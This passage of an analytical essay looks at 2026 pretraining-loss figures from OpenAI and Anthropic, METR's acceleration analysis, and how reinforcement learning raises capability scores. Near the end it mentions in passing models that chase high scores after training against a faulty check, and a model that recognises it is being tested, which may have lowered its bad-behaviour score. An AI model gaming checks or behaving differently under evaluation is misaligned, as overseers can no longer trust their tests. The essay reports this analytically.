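GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had made much larger, is the one exception in the flat stretch. Its loss of 0.876 was 0.037 below GPT-4's. OpenAI did not release a model with a lower loss until a year later, in February 2026, even though it had newer methods by then. The extra scale had therefore improved prediction, even if users found the product disappointing.

It is harder to tell whether the improvement was as large as a scaling law would predict. The lowest possible loss on this code must be below 0.732, because OpenAI's internal model reached that value. So at least 0.181 of GPT-4's loss was reducible, and GPT-4.5 removed at most 20% of the reducible loss. If Karpathy's estimate of a tenfold increase in compute is right, the scaling exponent was at most 0.10. The refitted Chinchilla exponent predicts that this much extra compute alone would remove 34%, and GPT-4.5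 should also have benefited from two years of better methods.

This is the best evidence in OpenAI's figures that returns to scale had fallen, but it is not strong. Karpathy's estimate is rough, and Hoffmann and colleagues' formula describes a broad mix of text, not one company's code. GPT-4.5 may also have trained on a smaller share of code than OpenAI's other models. A training recipe's loss floor can also be higher than the lowest possible loss, because the training text may differ from the test text. If the floor for GPT-4.5's recipe were 0.80, the improvement would be almost exactly what the refitted exponent predicts.

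### METR's trend analysis

Two days after OpenAI published its figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for the evaluation group METR, fitted two connected trends to the 13 released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left the internal model out of the fit, which avoids a mismatch in dates, because the chart dates released models by their release, which can come months after a developer finishes and tests them.

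The ratio is uncertain because the steep part of the trend depends on about five models released over nine months. 机器之心 reports METR's range for the ratio as about four to ten times. The ratio also depends on where the comparison starts, because the slow part includes the large drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If the slow part starts at GPT-4 instead, the loss falls by only 0.009 a year up to GPT-5.2, and the later rate is 17 times that.

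The reducible loss was smaller in 2026 than before, so under the formula for the annual fall it can't explain the acceleration. Either the exponent had increased or effective compute was growing faster. If the exponent stayed at 0.178, effective compute grew by a factor equal to the ratio of the old reducible loss to the new one, raised to the power 1/0.178. With a floor of 0.6, for example, the reducible loss was 0.288 for GPT-5.2 and 0.161 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a ratio of 1.79, which implies 26 times as much effective compute.

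| Assumed floor | Growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 (33 months) | Growth from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra (11 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 9 times |
| 0.6 | 1.6 times | 26 times |
| 0.7 | 2.0 times | 560 times |

The right-hand column is almost useless as an estimate because nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor. The middle column is more informative, since it shows that effective compute no more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, whatever the floor. Methods improved over that time, so OpenAI may have used no more compute to pretrain GPT-5.2 than it used for GPT-4. If so, the flat stretch resulted mostly from how much compute OpenAI put into its main models, which it was also trying to make cheaper to run.

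OpenAI's own explanation is its long-term investment in research and compute. According to 日本時事新聞, Pachocki wrote in a footnote that this accounted for most of the acceleration in 2026, and automated research for only a small part. But he credited AI with meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. According to an OpenAI report from 18 November, people came up with every idea that the pretraining staff considered important for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some staff said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant, and some said Codex had supplied a key insight.

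### Delayed improvements arriving together

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI released several years' worth of improvements within a few months. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that this should be the default assumption and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research. According to gw, OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before that, so it had unused compute. Once it had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated research and then enlarge its runs in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would be enough time for this, since outside estimates are that the largest training runs take three to four months.

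OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of this account. With a floor of 0.6, the reducible loss fell by 19% in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from 0.386 to 0.313. If it had kept falling by 19% a year until November 2026, the total loss would have reached 0.745. The same calculation with floors between 0.4 and 0.7 gives totals between 0.71 and 0.77. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 and the internal model's 0.732 are both within that range.

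The 2026 models thus brought OpenAI back to roughly where its early pace would have put it by then. This supports the idea of a backlog, although the early pace is estimated from only two models. Automated research could still have helped OpenAI catch up faster. Losses from 2027 should separate the two explanations better, because the fall in loss should slow once a backlog is gone, but stay fast or get faster if AI is increasingly speeding up pretraining research.

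### Gains in ability over the same years

The finished models kept improving even though the loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024. OpenAI's loss was hardly changing at the time.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the ECI and three other measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and tested how well each predicted later scores, repeating the test as more data was added. On the ECI, a set of mathematics tests and METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, the best description was one straight line for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. The fourth measure, from a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside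 tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so Epoch AI cautions that other abilities may not have improved as quickly.

The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when the loss began to fall quickly but growth in the ECI did not speed up as much, according to METR's analysis as 机器之心 reports it. Whether annual gains have slowed therefore depends on whether they are measured by loss or by ability, because the two followed different trends in 2024 and 2026.

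### Objections to OpenAI's measurements

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out code.

A small test set makes each loss less certain. But every model predicted the same text, so an easy passage would have lowered all the losses together, and the differences between models are more reliable than the losses themselves. Random error would also have raised some losses, yet the six from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra fall in order of release. If the models were equally good and differed only by chance, that order would come up once in 720 times. A bigger worry is that a small sample from one codebase may not represent code in general. Files in a codebase share names and conventions, so if OpenAI trained its later models on more of the rest of the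 codebase, they would predict the held-out files better without being much better at other code.

The tokenizer is another possible source of error. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o used a newer one of about 200,000, and Mowshowitz says OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. A larger vocabulary usually means longer tokens and so a higher loss per token. If the new tokenizer produced 3% fewer tokens on this code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal 0.877 on the old scale, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be 0.036 instead of 0.009.

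Correcting for this would make the years after GPT-4 look less like a plateau. It would not affect the comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. A new tokenizer could explain the whole fall without any better prediction only if it split the same code into 17% more tokens, and a larger vocabulary normally produces fewer.

Ord also objected that OpenAI measured the loss only on code, and that recent models train on more code than older ones. Patel and Han avoided comparing models by their loss on one fixed text for a similar reason. A model trained on more text like the fixed one will predict it better, even if it is no better at predicting anything else. Raschka cites working out how much code to include in training as an example of the unglamorous work behind some recent gains.

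Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested whether the choice of text matters. He computed the losses of the base models behind 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He used web text, code and miscellaneous text, with three datasets of each. All the text was newer than the models' training data, and he adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and he concluded that measuring loss on code makes little difference.

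This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't remove it. Larger models should predict every kind of text better, which alone would produce a strong correlation among models of such different sizes. That correlation could hide a moderate shift towards code within one company's models. Measuring the same 13 OpenAI models' losses on web text would show directly whether there was such a shift.

The last stage of pretraining can also affect the comparison. According to 机器之心, Kaplan points out that a developer can raise a base model's loss without making the finished model worse, by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by adding other training objectives. He is concerned that companies could do this to stay under a limit. But ordinary recipe changes could also move the loss a little without affecting the final product, and OpenAI must have changed its recipes many times in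 four years.

None of these objections seems enough to explain the whole decline in 2026. Together they cast doubt on its exact size, and therefore on METR's ratio of seven.

### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses on 4 December 2026 in response to Pachocki. These are the values that 机器之心 reports:

| Date | Released model | Loss | Internal model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 | |
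| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 | |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 0.250 | |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | 0.250 | |
| August 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 0.238 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 0.231 |
| Autumn 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | |
| November 2026 | | | 0.225 |

Loss also stopped falling for a time in Anthropic's models. Three Sonnet models had the same loss, as one would expect if they shared a base model. The loss then fell again, so figures from a second company are inconsistent with the idea that pretraining had stopped improving.

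机器之心 describes the curve as clearly steeper in 2026 and dates Fable 5.2 to September, although Anthropic announced it in November. The loss fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 it fell by 0.031 a year if the September date is right, or 0.022 if the November date is. The internal models improved faster, by 0.013 in three months, or about 0.05 a year, but three data points over three months are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic may take a while to release models as good as these. On either date, the rate of improvement rose much less for the released Claude models than for OpenAI's. OpenAI's acceleration may therefore be partly due to its own history, as the backlog explanation would predict.

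Fable 5.2's lower loss (0.237, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra) doesn't show that it predicts text better, because loss depends heavily on the test text and OpenAI used its own private code. Chinchilla's loss on chat logs was three times its loss on GitHub code, which is close to the ratio between these two losses.

The two losses are also in different units. At about 4 bytes per token, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would be roughly 0.19 per byte, which looks lower than Anthropic's figure. The annual falls are also hard to compare, because the two tests have different lowest achievable losses, and a drop of 0.02 may be a large share of the reducible loss on one and a small share on the other. Comparing the companies' base models would require measuring the loss per byte of both on the same text.

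### Loss against date and loss against compute

Both companies plotted loss against date. The curves refute the claim that pretraining progress had ended, because a permanent stop would have shown up in them. But they don't measure returns to scale. A company with very poor returns can still keep its loss falling if it spends enough or finds better methods, and when returns are excellent, loss may stay flat because the company doesn't train larger models. Raschka reads OpenAI's curve as proof that pretraining hasn't plateaued, but would still like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

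For OpenAI, outside estimates of compute allow a crude two-point version of that plot. Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 9.4 × 10^26 for GPT-6 Astra, a 45-fold increase, while the loss fell from 0.913 to 0.783. The exponent connecting the two points is 0.08 if the loss is assumed to have a floor of 0.4, and 0.25 if the floor is 0.7. The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178 is near the middle of this range, so the figures are consistent with an unchanged scaling law, but also with one whose exponent is half as large.

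Even this range includes gains that came from better data, design and training methods between 2023 and 2026 rather than from scale. Excluding them would lower the exponent by an unknown amount. The problem is probably worse for Anthropic, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP each, so better methods must account for much of the progress.

To measure returns to compute with the recipe held fixed, a company could train models with its 2023 recipe and its 2026 recipe at the same series of compute budgets and test them all on the same text. If the two curves of loss against compute had the same slope above the same floor, returns to compute would be unchanged, and the vertical distance between the curves would show how much the methods had improved. Small runs might not be enough, because Ardalani and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes can change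 as compute grows.

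## What reinforcement learning adds beyond pretraining

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls 2018 to 2023 the era of scaling up pretraining, which OpenAI increased about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Developers then turned to reinforcement learning, mainly on tasks whose answers a program can check. Scores rose a great deal, but the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published don't reflect this because they describe base models, before any post-training.

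### Attempt, check, reinforce

Reinforcement learning of this kind starts with a pretrained model and repeats a short cycle:

1. The model attempts a problem several times. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. A program checks each attempt, for example by comparing the final number with a known answer or by running the code the model wrote.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in successful attempts become more probable and those in failed attempts less probable.

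Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average score is 0.25. A common version of reinforcement learning subtracts this average from each score, so each right attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. Training then pushes the probability of every token in an attempt up or down in proportion to that weight. If checking a result often leads to right answers, the model will check more often, even though nobody wrote out an example of checking.

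When all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore depends on a starting model that sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has less than a 0.1% chance of solving it in eight tries.

In pretraining, the text supplies the correct token at every position. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from text it has written itself, and the checker gives one result for the whole attempt. A pass or fail carries at most 1 bit of information, even if the attempt was 20,000 tokens long. At 3 bits per token, the same amount of new human text would carry about 60,000 bits. These counts understate the value of reinforcement learning's signal, because most of the 60,000 bits concern wording, while the single bit concerns whether the answer was right. Still, the difference helps explain why developers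 don't train models this way from scratch.

### Compute at answer time

Models trained on checkable problems usually write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so 20,000 tokens of reasoning from a model of Chinchilla's size take about 2.8 × 10^15 FLOP, a hundred times as much as a 200-token answer. Training Chinchilla took as much compute as generating about 200 million of these chains of reasoning. Unlike training, reasoning uses compute again for every question and doesn't change the model's parameters.

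OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, shows the effect of answer-time compute alone. On a competition mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. With the same model, taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a separate scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that recent progress probably did not come mostly from ever longer answers, which would soon become too expensive to continue. A reader commenting on it suggests comparing how fast the cost of answering doubles with how fast the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles. If cost doubles more slowly, models are getting cheaper relative to the work they do.

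### Models with equal pretraining loss

In December 2026 Kaplan compared models by pretraining loss and by the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
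| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Losses can be compared only between models from the same company. OpenAI released o3 11 months after GPT-4o, and o3 scored 22 points higher with almost the same loss. Epoch AI found that, among models that don't reason at length, the highest score on its own index rose by only 6 points a year. At that rate, a 22-point gain would take more than three and a half years. Epoch AI's scores for o1 and o3, 142.7 and 147.1, are close to Anthropic's.

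The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o shows that lower loss still improves performance. Neither model reasons at length, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher with a loss 0.028 lower. But o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite starting from a worse base model.

Products that share a base model are expected to have matching losses, so it is more informative to look at how far their scores can differ. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. This is probably right, but o3 also uses more compute on each question, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Other post-training changed as well. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 2.9 points higher than its predecessor, although neither model reasoned at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, gained another 7.6 points.

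In 2026, well after the first reasoning models, scores were still rising with almost no change in loss. Loss hardly changed between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but the AECI score rose from 169.9 to 174.6. An internal model from August had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower.

### Nineteen models with downloadable weights

A few pairs of models can't show how much of the overall progress happens at constant loss. Ivanov estimated this in November 2026 from his 19 open-weight reasoning models by fitting

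ECI = a + b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date).

The constant b measures the change in score associated with a change in loss between models released at the same time, and c measures the yearly gain between models with the same loss. Ivanov estimated c at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so the estimate of c is 52% of their yearly improvement, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

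The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but c includes anything that improved with time and did not show up in the loss, such as longer reasoning, better example answers or training on the outputs of stronger models, so it does not isolate reinforcement learning. It also leaves out the gain from turning ordinary models into reasoning models, because all 19 models already reasoned. That may be why c is so much lower than the 24 points a year implied by GPT-4o and o3.

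The sample is small for separating the two effects. It covers 18 months, and if newer models also tend to have lower losses, different values of b and c can fit the data almost equally well. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on his machine. Restricting the analysis to one developer's models sometimes changed the result considerably, though 52% stayed within the error bars. The percentage also depends on what the 6.9 points are compared with. They would be 42% of the 16.6 points a year that he cites for the frontier as a whole.

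Ivanov concludes that a cap on base-model loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if his result applies to the leading companies' models. He considers that far from certain. Under a cap, developers would also put more effort into everything else, and c might rise.

### A curve with a ceiling

Pretraining has a formula for what more compute will buy. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues (2025) looked for one for reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They measured the share of held-out problems a model solved as training went on, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

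score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the score before training, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30%, the ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1:

| GPU-hours | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32.7% | |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 12.3 points |
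| 100,000 | 57.3% | 12.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 59.7% | 2.4 points |

This formula differs from a power law in degree. Pretraining loss also has a limit, the irreducible loss, and far above C_mid the distance to the ceiling in this formula shrinks as C^(−B), which is itself a power law. But with B = 1, ten times the compute removes about 90% of the remaining distance, whereas in pretraining it removes 34% of the reducible loss, using the refitted Chinchilla exponent. A run can therefore achieve nearly all of its possible gain within a few tenfold increases in compute, and a developer who extrapolated from the steep middle of the curve would greatly overestimate later performance.

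Khatri and colleagues found that some choices in the training recipe changed the performance ceiling, so a recipe that is ahead early in training can end up behind. Many other details, including the order of the problems and how the algorithm averages its updates, mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. For stable recipes, results from the first part of a run predicted the rest well, including in one run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

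Each ceiling applies to one model, recipe and set of problems, not to reinforcement learning in general. Developers can add harder problems or start from a better base model, and in these experiments a larger model had a higher ceiling. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say it is unclear to what extent further progress in post-training depends on better base models. They find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that does AI research better than any person. Khatri and colleagues' results neither support nor refute this, because their experiments used mathematics problems with known answers.

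Compute also limits how far developers can scale up reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer can increase it a hundredfold and only double the total. The next tenfold increase makes the total about 11 times the original. Some of the fast progress since 2024 may therefore come from a large increase in reinforcement learning that developers can't repeat without using far more total compute.

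### New abilities or old ones drawn out

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) examines whether this training creates new abilities. It measures pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts, often hundreds.

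An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves the first problem in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, because the model now nearly always takes the approach that suits the first problem. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. With 200 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves the first and has a 98% chance of solving the second, while the trained model solves only the first.

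Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already gave fairly high probabilities to the reasoning that the trained models produced. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised then, made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but did not expand the set of problems they could solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions could expand that set.

One objection is that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the correct number through bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also right, and found that the trained models then kept their lead even with many attempts. Another objection is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems. It solved some problems that the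 starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. But the starting model had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers, so this wasn't a test of an ordinary base model.

The distinction between creating an ability and making it more reliable matters less for long tasks. Suppose a model must get 200 steps right to complete a task. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will succeed about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises that to 99%, it will succeed 13% of the time. By Yue and colleagues' standard, the training has created no new ability, because the model could already do every step, but only the trained model can do the task in practice. Their evidence is persuasive for short problems and small models, but it is a weak guide to the effect of much longer training on tasks that take hours.

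### Reach beyond the trained tasks

Reinforcement learning works best where answers can be checked easily and reliably, and its clearest gains are in mathematics and programming. The programming test on which Epoch AI found no acceleration had unusual tasks, perhaps unlike anything developers had trained for.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added tasks that depend on judgement to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We would expect this if training mainly improves performance on tasks similar to the trained ones. But a low score doesn't show that training failed to help, since an earlier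 model might have scored even lower.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, notes that companies were paying for training exercises in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that nobody would need to build in such skills one at a time if models were close to learning as people do. This argument is stronger against the idea that a few exercises give a model general competence than against the possibility that thousands of varied exercises would. Similarly, Raventós and colleagues' transformers handled new tasks only after training on enough different ones.

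Kaplan thinks the base model affects how widely lessons carry over. Anthropic put four Claude models through post-training at about the same time and scored their bad behaviour in automated tests, where lower is better. According to 机器之心, the scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest base, to 3.10, 2.79 and finally 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could have lowered its score. Bad lessons can carry over too, and although Anthropic uses thousands of training exercises, intensive training on even one with a faulty check can make a model more inclined to chase high scores in general.

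### Why loss and ability followed different trends

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun that year, later compared companies separately. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Neither company sped up twice. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes mark the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the second needs no separate explanation from AI helping to develop AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits this awkwardly, because the three Sonnet models had already gained 10.5 AECI points in the eight months to February 2025, or about 16 a year.

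The timing of reinforcement learning explains why scores rose while OpenAI's loss was flat, but not why they did not rise faster when the loss began to drop steeply in 2026. In a preliminary note on 5 December 2026, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich hypothesised that models differ both in base-model loss and in how effectively they use a large number of output tokens, and that the balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models. The ECI and METR's capability index let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect both kinds of progress, while the loss reflects only the first.

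This can explain the steady scores of 2026 only if progress in using output tokens slowed at about the time pretraining sped up. That could have happened if OpenAI moved staff and compute from that work to pretraining, or if its reinforcement learning was nearing a ceiling of the kind Khatri and colleagues measured. Alternatively, a better base model may raise scores only after developers have adapted the later training to it, in which case the scores should catch up in 2027. Testing OpenAI's models again with a strict limit on output tokens would help to decide between these explanations. If METR's researchers are right, scores under that limit should start to rise faster in early 2026, when the loss starts to fall faster, even though the unrestricted scores do not.
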